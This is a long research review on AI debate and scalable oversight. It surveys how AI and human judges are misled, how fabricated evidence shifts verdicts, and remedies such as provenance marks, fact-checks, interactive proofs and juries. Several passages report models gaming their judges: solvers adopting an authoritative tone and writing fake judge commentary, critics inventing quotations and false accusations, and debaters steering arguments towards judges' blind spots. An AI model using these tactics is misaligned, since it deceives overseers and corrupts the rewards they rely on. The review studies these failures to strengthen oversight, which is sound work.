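The models were nevertheless more persuasive when they defended their own views. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the judge's own views could also explain it. The judge was another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, instructed to be objective, and it tended to choose the same side of a question whoever argued for it. If it shared the debaters' moral views, those views would win more often for that reason alone. No judge with the described character decided the debates, so the experiment shows that models try to please a judge but not that doing so works.

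A separate AI judge compared single arguments by the same model and generally preferred those that went against the model's own view. It rated them clearer and more relevant, and they contained more evidence and examples. A well-supported argument is therefore a poor sign that its conclusion matches the model's own view.

### What training rewards

AI judges can accept a wrong answer even when no one makes a special effort to persuade them. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 judges on correct and incorrect answers. When a wrong answer came with an ordinary plausible explanation, judges rejected it 12.7 percentage points less often. Deliberately persuasive text had almost the same effect (12.5 points). When shown an explanation, judges accepted more than a third of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect" without one.

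Training against a judge like this gives a model many chances to find whatever the judge accepts. In Wang (2026), *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, small models were trained on school mathematics problems with another model's approval as their only reward. Under one judge, the share of answers accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. Better judges were fooled less. The accepted mistakes included fluent solutions in which only the last sum was wrong.

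In a 2026 training experiment, Kenton and colleagues compared a model that faced its judge alone with one that also faced a critic. The model without a critic kept earning higher rewards, but its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. It came to rely on an authoritative tone and unjustified claims. The judge's reviews shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The gain at the peak is small, but avoiding the later decline may matter more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy starts to fall and training should stop.

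Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. The model that worked alone then learned to exploit the judge even faster. Adding a critic slowed this down, and letting the first model reply to the critic slowed it further. With that reply, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the standard judge with only a critic. The reply made no difference with the standard judge.

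The critic had the same incentive with both judges, but its honesty depended on which one it faced. With the standard judge, it mostly pointed out steps that the solution had really skipped or quibbled over the wording of the problem, which rarely won a majority of the judge's votes. With the weakened judge, which no longer worked through the mathematics, it relied mainly on bluffs, such as the invented quotations described earlier and false accusations that the solver had misread the question.

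Instructions made little difference to the critic. In one version, the researchers told it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws, and in another, to make the strongest case against the solution. The critic ended up equally combative in both, because its reward rose whenever the solver's fell. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, it also soon learned during training to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, because correct solutions were an easier way to win.

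In a post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues explain why they tolerate a critic that lies. They keep only the solver's first answer when they use the model, and they compare the critic to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest possible case whether or not the client is guilty. They argue that a lying critic does no harm if it pushes the solver towards answers that survive any attack. They admit that their critic fell short of this ideal and made many "silly, surface level attempts to convince the judge". They also had to limit the critic to 150 words, because without a limit it won nearly every exchange and accuracy collapsed. The limit may keep it from explaining a subtle mistake.

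The researchers also trained a critic using the correct answers, and it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. But it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, so a debater can know the truth and still struggle to get a judge to accept it.

### How much depends on invented evidence

Costello and colleagues' accuracy instruction gives the most direct estimate. It reduced GPT-4o's power to mislead by about 60%, but by only about a third in conversations where the model still argued for the false theory. Among the standard model's misleading conversations, the quarter with the most accurate claims raised belief by 11.5 points, almost the same as the overall average. This comparison is not controlled, because some theories have more true facts in their favour than others. Similarly, among newer models, Claude's share of false claims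 was half of Gemini's, but Claude raised belief in the theories more.

Much of the persuasive effect therefore remains when speakers don't invent evidence, at least on topics like these. Invented claims persuade listeners about as much as true ones, so inventing evidence mainly helps a speaker who has run out of real evidence. How soon that happens depends on the subject. Conspiracy theories and political issues offer plenty of true facts that suggest a false conclusion. A long story usually contains some line that a debater can quote out of context. A correct mathematical solution contains no real error, so a critic who must attack it can only quibble or make something up.

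A rule against fabrication would help most when judging mathematics or code, where a false objection must misstate something on the page. In a dispute over how to interpret agreed facts, a dishonest debater could still use most of its methods. An opponent's reply may not cancel them out, because the judges in Liu and colleagues' study could read one and the style of the argument still influenced their verdicts.

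## Does cheap fabrication make judges better or worse at rewarding the truth?

When evidence is easy to fake, judges could do worse because real evidence gets buried under fakes, or better because liars have more chances to get caught. None of the experiments described so far had human judges decide the same debates with and without fabrication, so they can't show which effect is larger. Simple arithmetic can still show what the answer depends on.

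Below, "honest debater" means the debater defending the right answer and "liar" means the one defending the wrong answer, although either might have an incentive to fake a quotation.

### Why it could make judges worse

The honest debater usually has more real evidence to show. In the earlier worked example, supporting passages existed for 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. This difference is the honest debater's biggest advantage when nobody can fake a passage, but a liar who can fake passages freely can remove it by inventing a few lines.

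When evidence can be faked, the verdict depends on what the judge already believed, and a dishonest debater can exploit that. This happened even in Michael and colleagues' human debates, where software verified the quotations. In 29% of the mistaken verdicts, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition the judge held.

A dishonest debater can also call the honest debater's real evidence fake, as politicians do when they exploit the liar's dividend. The accusation takes only a sentence to make, and the judge can't disprove it because they don't have access to the source. In Michael and colleagues' study, some judges chose the wrong answer because the dishonest debater convinced them that the honest one was lying.

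Training would then reward agreement with the judge. The models in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* already tended to take the judge's likely side when they knew something about the judge's character. In Carro and colleagues' main debate condition, most human judges kept their initial answer, so the debater defending it won 75% of the time, while the debater defending the true answer won 57.6%. These debaters did not know what the judges believed, but one who knew and could choose a side would have won more often by agreeing with the judge than by telling the truth.

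### Why it could make them better, or no worse

In a debate, an opponent who knows the source gains by exposing a fake. In Kenton and colleagues' training experiment, a model that faced its judge without an opponent learned to add commentary to its solutions, written as if by the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions included such commentary when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The model that trained against a critic did not learn to do this.

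An exposed fake can also discredit the debater who made it. Suppose, as in the earlier formula, that only debaters without real evidence fake it, and that they do so at the same rate on both sides. Since 90% of liars and 20% of honest debaters have no real evidence, a fake is 4.5 times as likely to come from a liar. A judge who gave the honest debater's answer a probability of 0.3 should raise it to 0.66 after learning that the other side's quotation was fake.

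This ratio doesn't depend on how common faking is. When most debaters without evidence fake it, unverified evidence becomes almost worthless, but an exposed fake is still just as informative. But the argument fails if honest debaters find that invented quotations win more often than real ones and start inventing them too. The judge could then learn little from an exposed fake about who is right.

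Michael and colleagues' consultancies suggest that judges learn from catching a lie. When GPT-4 was the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended the wrong answer and 74% if it defended the right one. Michael and colleagues suspect that a badly told lie gave the consultant away, but that nothing comparable could clear an honest one.

Being wary can also protect a judge from a persuasive liar. The mainstream judges in Rahman and colleagues' study became less accurate after talking to a consultant, so they would have done better to ignore the consultant.

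Fabrication may not ruin the training even if it leads to wrong verdicts. Kenton and colleagues told a critic to mislead a weakened judge. The critic invented arithmetic errors and bluffed often, and the judge believed it. Training did not correct the critic's behavior, but the solver's accuracy still improved about as much as with an ordinary critic.

### Three judges

The trusting judge, the first of three who cannot see the source, believes whatever the debaters show and guesses when the two sides look equal. In the worked example, this judge is right in 85% of debates if nobody fakes evidence. If liars always fake and honest debaters never do, accuracy falls to 40%. In 80% of debates, the honest debater has a real passage to match the liar's fake, so the judge guesses. In the other 20%, the honest debater has no passage and loses. Honest debaters would then have a reason to fake as well,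 and if they always did, accuracy would be 50%.

The dismissive judge ignores all evidence and follows the prior. This judge's accuracy is therefore *q*, the share of questions on which the prior is right, however many fakes there are.

The checking judge follows the prior unless someone's dishonesty comes to light. Let *c* be the share of debates in which the opponent exposes the liar to the judge's satisfaction, and *d* the share in which the judge wrongly discredits the honest debater. The judge is right in the first group, wrong in the second, and right in a share *q* of the rest. Accuracy is therefore:

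*A* = *c* + (1 − *c* − *d*)*q*

The honest debater wins a share *A* of debates and the liar wins the rest, so judges reward honesty on balance only if *A* is above one half.

The table shows the results for two values of *q*. The lower value, 0.413, is the accuracy of Carro and colleagues' judges before the debate. By design, about half of those judges began with a false general belief, so 0.413 is not an estimate of how often people are right. The values of *c* and *d* are invented, so the table is only an illustration.

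| Judge | Accuracy if *q* = 0.413 | Accuracy if *q* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting, when both sides always have something to show | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Dismissive | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Checking, *c* = 0.3, *d* = 0 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Checking, *c* = 0.3, *d* = 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Checking, *c* = 0.2, *d* = 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Checking, *c* = 0.1, *d* = 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.52 |

If *q* is 0.413 and the judge never discredits an honest debater (*d* = 0), *c* must be above about 0.15 for the honest debater to win more often than the liar. If *d* is 0.1, *c* must be above 0.22. When *c* and *d* are both 0.2, the liar wins 55% of debates, so training pushes debaters towards falsehood even though the judge catches one liar in five.

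When *q* is 0.7, the same judge is right 62% of the time. Even a judge who never caught a liar would reward honesty on balance, as long as *d* was below about 0.29.

Becoming more suspicious can therefore help or hurt. When both sides always have evidence to show, a trusting judge who becomes dismissive goes from a 0.5 chance of rewarding the truth to a chance of *q*, which is higher if the prior is usually right and lower if it is usually wrong.

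Fabrication would have to backfire on liars very often to leave the judge better off than with no fakes. To match the trusting judge's original 85% with *d* at zero, *c* would have to be 0.5 if *q* is 0.7, and about 0.74 if *q* is 0.413. A liar who expected to be caught that often would probably stop faking. The threat of exposure can therefore limit the damage from easy fabrication, but it is less likely to make fabrication help the judge.

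### Where falling back on the prior does harm

Judges who fall back on ordinary opinion do more harm the more often that opinion is wrong about the subject. People most need oversight on questions they cannot answer well themselves, so debate could perform worst on those questions.

However, hard questions do not always have a low *q*. A judge with no knowledge of a subject and no leaning is right half the time on questions with two answers, and honesty is then the better strategy whenever *c* is larger than *d*. *q* falls below one half only when something pulls judges towards the wrong answer, such as a common misconception or an explanation that sounds right. This happened in the earlier story of the interstellar visitor, where common sense counted against the truth.

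An average can also hide the questions on which judges fail. Suppose *q* is 0.7, *c* is 0.3 and *d* is 0.1. Overall accuracy is 0.72, but the honest debater wins 90% of debates when the judge's prior is right and only 30% when it is wrong. On the 30% of questions where the prior is wrong, the reward favours the false answer by more than two to one.

### True and false accusations

An opponent who has read the story will usually notice an invented passage, but convincing the judge that it is invented is harder. Liu and colleagues point out that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as a flaw.

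A judge who cannot tell true accusations of forgery from false ones might believe both equally often. Then *c* equals *d*, and accuracy lies between *q* and one half. Believing more accusations raises accuracy to at most 0.5 if *q* is 0.413, and lowers it toward 0.5 if *q* is 0.7. Accusations alone therefore cannot make honesty the winning strategy when judges start out mostly wrong. The judge needs some sign that distinguishes real forgeries from false accusations, such as a contradiction in the debate itself.

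Letting the accused side reply may help the judge find such signs. When Kenton and colleagues let the solver reply to a bluffing critic, the solver used bold text, capital letters and accusations of its own. Even so, the weakened judge focused more on the mathematical details than it did without the reply.

Punishing liars more harshly does not solve the problem. According to Michael and colleagues, the original debate proposal would have judges penalise an exposed lie as heavily as possible. They did not ask their own judges to do this, because honest debaters make mistakes and it can be hard to tell whether someone really lied. In one debate the honest debater misread part of the story, and in another the honest debater lied on purpose, thinking it would help. A strict rule would increase *c*, but it would also increase *d* whenever the honest side said something false.

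Judges also need to give debaters time to refute each other's lies. In 25% of the mistaken verdicts in Michael and colleagues' human debates, the judge had ended the debate after one round, before either debater could respond to the other.

More checking can increase *d* as well as *c*. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses a person who questions a single AI system about a claim and rejects the claim as soon as one check fails. Each extra check gives the person another chance to catch a false claim, but also to reject a true one by mistake.

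One of their examples is a conference schedule that an AI system says has no conflicts. Suppose the schedule must meet ten requirements and breaks one of them. An organiser who checks requirements at random has a 41% chance of finding the conflict within five checks and an 88% chance within twenty. Now suppose each check also has a 2% chance of wrongly failing a requirement that the schedule meets. A perfect schedule would pass all five checks 90% of the time, but all twenty only 67% of the time.

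Zhang and colleagues show that several small checks can work better than one large one if each small check is easy enough. But they assume, rather than measure, how reliably people carry out checks. In their simulations, a second language model did the checking.

Checks may also fail because judges look for the wrong thing. In Recchia and colleagues' study, online research made participants more confident even in GPT-4's wrong answers. A judge who responds to research this way spends time checking without raising *c*.

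### From verdicts to training

The threshold of one half also appears in a theory of how models learn from unreliable rewards. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) considers a grader that sometimes rewards wrong answers and sometimes rejects right ones. It defines *J* as the share of right answers rewarded minus the share of wrong answers rewarded. Training gradually eliminates wrong answers if *J* is positive and lets them take over if *J* is negative. If right answers win a share *A* of two-sided debates, wrong answers win 1 − *A*, so *J* is 2*A* − 1 and changes sign when *A* is one half.

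Rad and colleagues tested this by corrupting the rewards of a small model learning to write Python programs. The model's accuracy on new problems rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative. In the theory, errors that leave *J* above zero slow learning but do not change the final result. For example, an *A* of 0.55 gives a *J* of 0.1, so when half of a model's answers are wrong, it would learn about a tenth as fast from this judge as from a perfect one.

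This is reassuring for a judge who is right only slightly more than half the time. But the basic theory assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to fool the judge, while a real model can learn which ones do so most often.

The average value of *J* can also be misleading. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training with software tests that accepted too many programs but still separated right from wrong on average. As the theory predicts, training did not amplify wrong solutions overall. But nearly half of the reward that leaked through the weak tests went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks the researchers could have identified in advance. A debate judge with a good average *J* could likewise keep rewarding the same false answers on questions where its prior is wrong.

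Rewarding honesty is harder when a debater can choose its side and knows what the judge believes. On questions where the judge's prior is right, telling the truth and agreeing with the judge are the same strategy. Where the prior is wrong, telling the truth wins a share *c* of debates and agreeing with the judge wins 1 − *c*. Telling the truth is therefore the better strategy only if *c* is above one half, whatever *q* and *d* are. For example, with *q* at 0.7, *c* at 0.3 and *d* at 0.1, a debater wins 84% of debates by agreeing with the judge and 72% by telling the truth, which is still more than it would win by lying.

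### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that each debate ends in a win or a loss, but real judges can partly believe a claim, and the reward can reflect this. Michael and colleagues scored each debater by the logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. An honest debater who raised that probability from 0.2 to 0.4 would still lose the verdict but would score better. Such scores could reward good evidence even when it rarely changes the verdict, but they could also reward a fake that the judge only half believes.

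The formula also treats each debate as independent of earlier ones. A judge who met the same debaters repeatedly could stop trusting one after exposing a fake, which would make faking riskier. But Kenton and colleagues trained a single model to play both sides, so a judge who remembered that it had once invented a quotation would have equal reason to distrust the honest and dishonest sides in the next debate.

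The most serious omission is that debaters adapt, so *q*, *c* and *d* would change during training. Liars would learn which fakes the opponent cannot disprove, and both sides would learn which accusations the judge believes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns of a similar problem with AI agents that do safety research. When these agents are under pressure to satisfy human reviewers, their remaining mistakes tend to be the ones the reviewers are least likely to catch.

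Debaters could also change *q* by changing what the judge has to decide. The UK AI Security Institute's post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* points out that people may be right about most ordinary questions but not about the ones that trained debaters put to them. If people are wrong about only 5% of ordinary questions, debaters who learn to steer every argument towards that 5% could reduce *q* from 0.95 to nearly zero without the judge changing at all.

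Opponents can adapt too, and debate may depend on this. When Kenton and colleagues used critics that did not learn alongside the solver, debate did no better than training without a critic. They still think that, with current models, debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them, for example with a word limit.

### What researchers have measured

The measured value of *q* was 0.413 in Carro and colleagues' main debate condition and about 0.63 in Rahman and colleagues' debates about COVID-19. Most of Michael and colleagues' judges started close to 50%. These figures depend on which questions and judges the researchers chose.

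Nobody knows *q* for the questions people most want AI systems to answer. A reader of the UK AI Security Institute's post asked how to measure human error without correct answers for comparison. The reply suggested giving teams of experts more time on some of the questions, which could provide a rough estimate.

No study has measured *c* or *d* for human judges in debates where both sides can freely fake evidence. The closest human figures are the shares of judges who changed their minds for any reason. In Carro and colleagues' main debate condition, 35% of the judges who began with the wrong answer switched to the right one, and 11% of those who began with the right answer switched to the wrong one. For Rahman and colleagues' mainstream judges, the figures were about 43% and 13%.

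If we use these rates as *c* and *d*, honesty would be an advantage on balance in both studies. But in both, fewer than half of the judges who started out wrong changed their minds, so a debater who knew the judge's opinion would still have won more often by agreeing with it. The rates could also be quite different once debaters learned to fake evidence and judges knew it.

Michael and colleagues offer a little evidence about *d*. Only about two of their 154 human debates produced mistaken verdicts in which the honest debater was caught saying something false. This suggests that honest debaters rarely discredit themselves when software verifies the quotations. Without the software, a liar could also accuse them of forging real quotations.

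For AI judges, the best figures come from Elasky and colleagues. In the three pairs of models that benefited from a critic, the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions that it rejected stayed about the same. This is the desired pattern, in which *c* rises and *d* stays low.

However, these judges could see the whole solution, and the critics had little reason to lie. The critics' rates of false objections could therefore understate *d* for critics who win only when the other side loses. Kenton and colleagues studied such a critic, but they do not report how often its invented quotations won a debate.

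## What could give a non-expert judge evidence worth trusting?

In the earlier formula, a judge's accuracy rises if opponents expose more fakes (higher *c*), if honest debaters lose credibility less often (lower *d*), or if the judge starts out right about more questions (higher *q*). Many proposed remedies improve one of these but worsen another.

### Marks that show where evidence came from

In the story experiments, software could compare each quotation with the text. Viewers usually have no original to compare a photograph or video with, so technology and media companies have developed provenance marks, which record a file's creator and its later edits. Under the standard written by C2PA, an industry coalition, cameras and editing programs add a cryptographic signature to this record so that later tampering can be detected.

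A mark of this kind could help people reject fakes and give them a reason to believe genuine recordings. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 595 people in Britain and the United States. Participants scrolled through an imitation Twitter feed and rated how much they trusted each picture or video and how accurate they thought its claim was. They then rated the same posts again with provenance records attached.

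Trust in deceptive posts mostly fell, especially when the record showed that somebody had combined several images into one. But some ratings of honest posts also became less accurate. When the record was incomplete or invalid, people trusted the post less, and some stopped believing honest media. Seeing the posts a second time could explain part of the overall change, but not why incomplete records produced worse results than complete ones.

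Feng and colleagues conclude that people confuse the credibility of the record with the credibility of the content. A gap in the record may only mean that someone used an old editing program. Still, some of this doubt could be reasonable. In the earlier example, genuine evidence exists for 80% of true claims and 10% of false ones. If everybody without genuine evidence fakes it, evidence is worthless. Now suppose that 60% of genuine items carry a valid mark, and 5% of fakes get one too.

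| What the judge sees | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Judge with prior 0.5 ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence with a mark | 0.49 | 0.105 | 4.7 | 0.82 |
| Evidence without a mark | 0.51 | 0.895 | 0.57 | 0.36 |

The mark makes evidence useful again, but unmarked evidence now counts against the claim even when it is genuine. For 32% of true claims, the honest side has genuine evidence but no mark to prove it. This share shrinks as more genuine items carry marks, so the scheme works best once nearly everyone uses it. Feng and colleagues expect incomplete and invalid records to be common for a long time after such marks come into use.

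### Fact-checks and warnings

Unlike a provenance record, a fact-check gives viewers a conclusion. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,085 people, using fakes that implicated an innocent politician in a scandal about sex, corruption or prejudice. The fake videos worsened people's attitudes towards the politician and made them less willing to vote for them, whether the videos were made with AI or cruder editing. Text-only fakes had neither effect. A journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the harm from the videos and sometimes eliminated it.

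This is a better result than Clark and Lewandowsky got from warnings, which removed only part of a fake confession's effect. A fact-check can explain what really happened, which may matter if, as Spearing and colleagues suggested, people keep relying on a fake when they have no other account of events. But the two results are hard to compare, because Dan measured opinions of a politician and Clark and Lewandowsky measured judgements of guilt.

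Fact-checking takes skilled people a lot of time, and false posts often spread faster than anyone can check them. It also requires someone who can find out the truth. In the reading experiments, a fact-checker with a copy of the story could have settled any dispute over quotations, but a fact-checker would be little help with a scientific question that no available expert can answer.

Warnings take less work, and a warning would not even have to identify the fake if people could find it once they knew it was there. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, with 1,093 people in Britain and five clips of the actor Tom Cruise. One group saw only genuine clips. Two others saw four genuine clips and a high-quality deepfake, and one of these two was told beforehand that at least one clip was fake.

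Without the warning, 32.9% of people who saw the deepfake noticed something out of the ordinary, compared with 34.1% of people who saw only genuine clips. With the warning, 21.6% picked only the deepfake, and nearly half called more than one clip fake. Among those who chose a single clip, about two in five were right, twice the rate expected from guessing. So people saw some signs of the fake, but most also suspected a real clip.

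A useful warning therefore has to say which item is fake, and people have to trust whoever issues it. Lewis and colleagues point out that viewers may dismiss such warnings as politically motivated. Viewers also have reason to be cautious when fakes are rare, because many of the flagged videos can be genuine. If a platform flags 80% of fakes and 5% of genuine videos, and one video in twenty is fake, only 46% of flagged videos are fake. If half of all videos are fake, the figure is 94%.

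In an AI debate, the opponent already gives specific warnings, but its task is to win. A neutral system with its own access to the source could give them instead.

### Letting judges look for themselves

Judges could also look for evidence outside the debate. In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) paid Americans on the website Mechanical Turk to rate how misleading 368 news articles were. For each article, one group of raters only read it. A second group also searched for evidence and submitted the best link they found. A third group read links that the second group had submitted, including the most popular ones among liberals and among conservatives. Each group had 18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives.

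| | No research | Own search | Links from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between liberal and conservative ratings, all articles | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| The same, political articles that Facebook had flagged for possible checking | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Raters needed to do as well as one journalist | 7.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Raters needed to do as well as three journalists | More than 54 | 15.2 | More than 54 |

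The last two rows show how well a group's average rating predicted the rating of another journalist. Looking at evidence brought liberals' and conservatives' ratings closer to each other and to the journalists' ratings. It made little difference to partisan disagreement on a second collection, of popular stories from mainstream and low-quality sites, where the correlations were 0.83, 0.83 and 0.85.

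Many people dropped out of the demanding search task or failed its entry test, so those who remained may have been unusually careful. This selection can't easily explain the results for people who read others' links, because about as many people qualified in that group as in the group that did no research.

Raters were paid a dollar per rating if they did research and 50 cents if they didn't. But research also roughly halved the number of raters needed to match one journalist, so the cost would be about $4 an article either way.

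Searching online for information about false news stories can also make people more likely to believe them, as Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) found across five experiments in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. According to Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it*, one of these experiments had 3,006 participants, and those encouraged to search were 19% more likely to rate false stories as true. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality information. Aslett and colleagues also report that searching increased belief in true stories from low-quality sources, so at least part of the effect was a general increase in belief rather than a reduced ability to tell true stories from false ones.

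*COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* (2023), a smaller study, found the opposite. After 104 people searched online, their average credibility rating for the content of misleading videos fell from 2.2 to 1.9.

The difference may come from which sources were available. Aslett and colleagues used recently published stories, which reliable outlets might not have covered yet, whereas health authorities had written a lot about COVID-19. A judge in an AI debate about a new or obscure question would be more like the participants who found mostly poor sources. Recchia and colleagues' participants, who became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after researching them, may also have found mostly poor sources.

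### Checks with known error rates

The chance that a search will expose a false claim is unknown. Zhang and colleagues instead start from checks whose chance of failure can be calculated. Their model is the interactive proof, an idea from computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover and should almost never accept a false claim. In their version, the verifier is a person and the prover is an AI system that may lie.

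The guarantee depends on two rates. Let *s* be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check when the person carries it out correctly, whatever the AI system answers. Let *r* be the lowest probability that the person does carry it out correctly. In the worst case, a check that the person gets wrong always passes, so a false claim passes with probability of at most:

1 − *r*(1 − *s*)

The person accepts the claim only after enough checks have passed.

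In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, an AI system multiplies two matrices (grids of numbers), and a person wants to know whether the result is right. The person could repeat the whole multiplication or use a shortcut called Freivalds' check. In this check, the person multiplies a random list of zeros and ones by the two original matrices in turn, multiplies the same list by the AI's result, and sees whether the answers match. A wrong result fails this test at least half the time, so *s* is 0.5. Zhang and colleagues assume that the person gets the full multiplication right 93.8% of the time and each shortcut check right about 99.1% of the time.

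1. With the full multiplication, *s* is 0, so the person accepts a wrong result at most 6.2% of the time.
2. With one shortcut, a wrong result passes at most 1 − 0.991 × 0.5, or about 50.4%, of the time.
3. With five shortcuts, it passes all of them at most 0.504⁵, or about 3.3%, of the time.
4. A correct result has to survive all five as well. If the AI system supplies what the person needs 99% of the time, the person accepts a correct result at least (0.99 × 0.991)⁵, or about 91%, of the time.

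Someone who wants to accept no more than 5% of wrong results should therefore use the five weak checks instead of the single complete one. This depends on the person's assumed reliability, since the complete check would also be good enough if they got the full multiplication right 96.6% of the time.

Random checks work badly when they are unlikely to land on the error. Suppose the conference schedule described earlier must meet 100 requirements instead of ten and still breaks only one, and the organiser checks requirements at random with 90% reliability. A single check then passes the bad schedule up to 99.1% of the time, so the organiser must require 332 passes in a row to keep the risk of accepting it below 5%. If the organiser gets one check in ten wrong, even a perfect schedule might have almost no chance of passing all 332.

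An opponent could make this far easier by naming the two sessions that clash. The organiser could then confirm or dismiss the accusation with one comparison instead of 332. Kovařík and Carey's model of debate relied on the same idea. Zhang and colleagues study only one AI system, so their guarantees do not cover this arrangement. Still, the example suggests that an opponent helps a judge much more when the judge can look at the source, even briefly.

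Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which one language model questioned another without following prescribed checks. When the answering model was told to defend a wrong answer to a difficult science question, the questioner accepted that answer 6% of the time. The rate was 9% when the answering model was also told that the questioner was a smaller model, but the difference could be chance. When the answering model was trying to be right, the questioner accepted only 67% of its correct first answers without a revision, so its success against lies probably comes partly from doubting answers in general. On a harder set of questions, it accepted 32% of wrong first answers and 25% of right ones.

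The theory therefore protects against believing fakes only where a check has a known chance of exposing them. It also requires *r* to hold when the AI system presents accurate information in a way that makes the check harder.

### Letting a debater overrule the judge

Checking helps less when the judge is wrong about what the right answer to a check looks like. Geoffrey Irving's 2025 post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a protocol for judges with systematic misconceptions.

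Irving treats a debate as a shortcut through a much longer procedure, which would ask people a huge number of small questions and combine their answers. He assumes that people answer at most a share ε of these questions wrongly, and that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false:

1. Bob chooses a rule that marks some of the questions a person might have to answer.
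2. The rule may mark at most a share ε of them.
3. Alice and Bob debate until they reach questions for the person to answer.
4. If Bob's rule marks one of these questions, Bob can replace the person's answer with any answer he likes. Otherwise the person's answer stands.

If Alice's case for a false statement depends on people's mistakes, Bob can mark those questions and correct the answers. But he can also replace correct answers with wrong ones, so with perfect play, Alice wins only if her argument would still hold after changes to any share ε of the answers.

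For example, suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule the person on ten. If Alice's case needs three specific answers, Bob can defeat it by changing one, even if the statement is true. If she has 21 lines of evidence, each resting on a different question, and needs only a majority of them, Bob can defeat ten and she still wins with the other eleven, provided people answer those questions correctly. The protocol protects against wrong priors, but true statements with only a few lines of evidence lose.

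Bob's rule would be far too long to write down, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate and asking Cliff whether to reject each question. Cliff starts afresh for each question, so he can't adjust his answers to how the debate is going. Testing him on a sample of questions in advance shows whether he rejects too many. This approach is difficult because Cliff must have worked out a good strategy before the debate begins.

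In the comments, Wei Dai raised the problem of estimating ε when nobody knows the right answers. Irving suggested that developers could use teams of experts to get a rough estimate, or choose a practical value by raising ε until the system stops making progress on its task and then lowering it a little. Irving said the second option "isn't amazing". Developers would learn how much error the protocol can tolerate while remaining useful, but not whether people make fewer errors than that.

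Wei Dai also doubted that many true statements would survive. In his analogy, the debate is about whether one computer program will ever stop running, and a perfect oracle replaces the person. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers about all possible programs are relevant to that one, so Bob could change all the relevant answers and stay within his limit. Irving's reply did not address this.

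ε also depends on which questions are included, because trained debaters may steer towards the ones that people get wrong. Developers can observe which questions arise in debates, but they still have to assume an error rate for those questions. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argued that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and that manipulation produces mistakes in a predictable direction. If so, debaters could increase the error rate that the protocol treats as fixed.

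### More than one judge

Other judges may also correct a judge's mistakes. The classic argument for this is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) lists its conditions: every voter is more likely to be right than wrong, their errors are uncorrelated, and they do not influence each other before voting. Under these conditions, if each judge is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among 11 judges is right about 75% of the time, and among 101 judges about 98%.

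*Bridging Dependence* (2026) notes that correlated errors can erode or reverse this advantage. If all the judges share a correct intuition about 60% of questions and a wrong one about the rest, each is still right 60% of the time, but 101 of them do no better than one.

In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider juries as a defence against debaters who exploit their judge. A trick that depends on one judge's weakness will not win a majority unless it also works on others. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues predict that majority voting will preserve biases the judges share, however large the panel. They also argue that a jury's performance on the worst claims debaters could present matters more than its average performance.

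This makes the condition stricter than Condorcet's. Suppose three judges each have a blind spot covering 10% of questions. The jury is safe only if no two blind spots overlap. If all three share the same blind spot, a debater can fool the majority on that 10% of questions. If the blind spots are independent, at least two judges will still be blind on 2.8% of questions, and a debater who can steer the argument will look for those.

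It is hard to get AI judges to make independent errors. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, increasing AI panels from three judges to seven did not significantly change their accuracy. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that juries combining different families of models, all given the same instructions, were less accurate than they would have been with independent errors. Using stronger judges reduces some biases but doesn't eliminate them. In the same study, the smallest model changed 32% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, and the strongest models still changed 12% to 15%.

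Resnick and colleagues' results suggest that independence matters for people too. About 16 people who searched separately did as well as three journalists, but 54 people who read the same set of links did not. The researchers suspect that the shared links led people to the same mistakes. Liberals and conservatives also agreed most when they read those links, so less partisan disagreement does not always mean a better jury.

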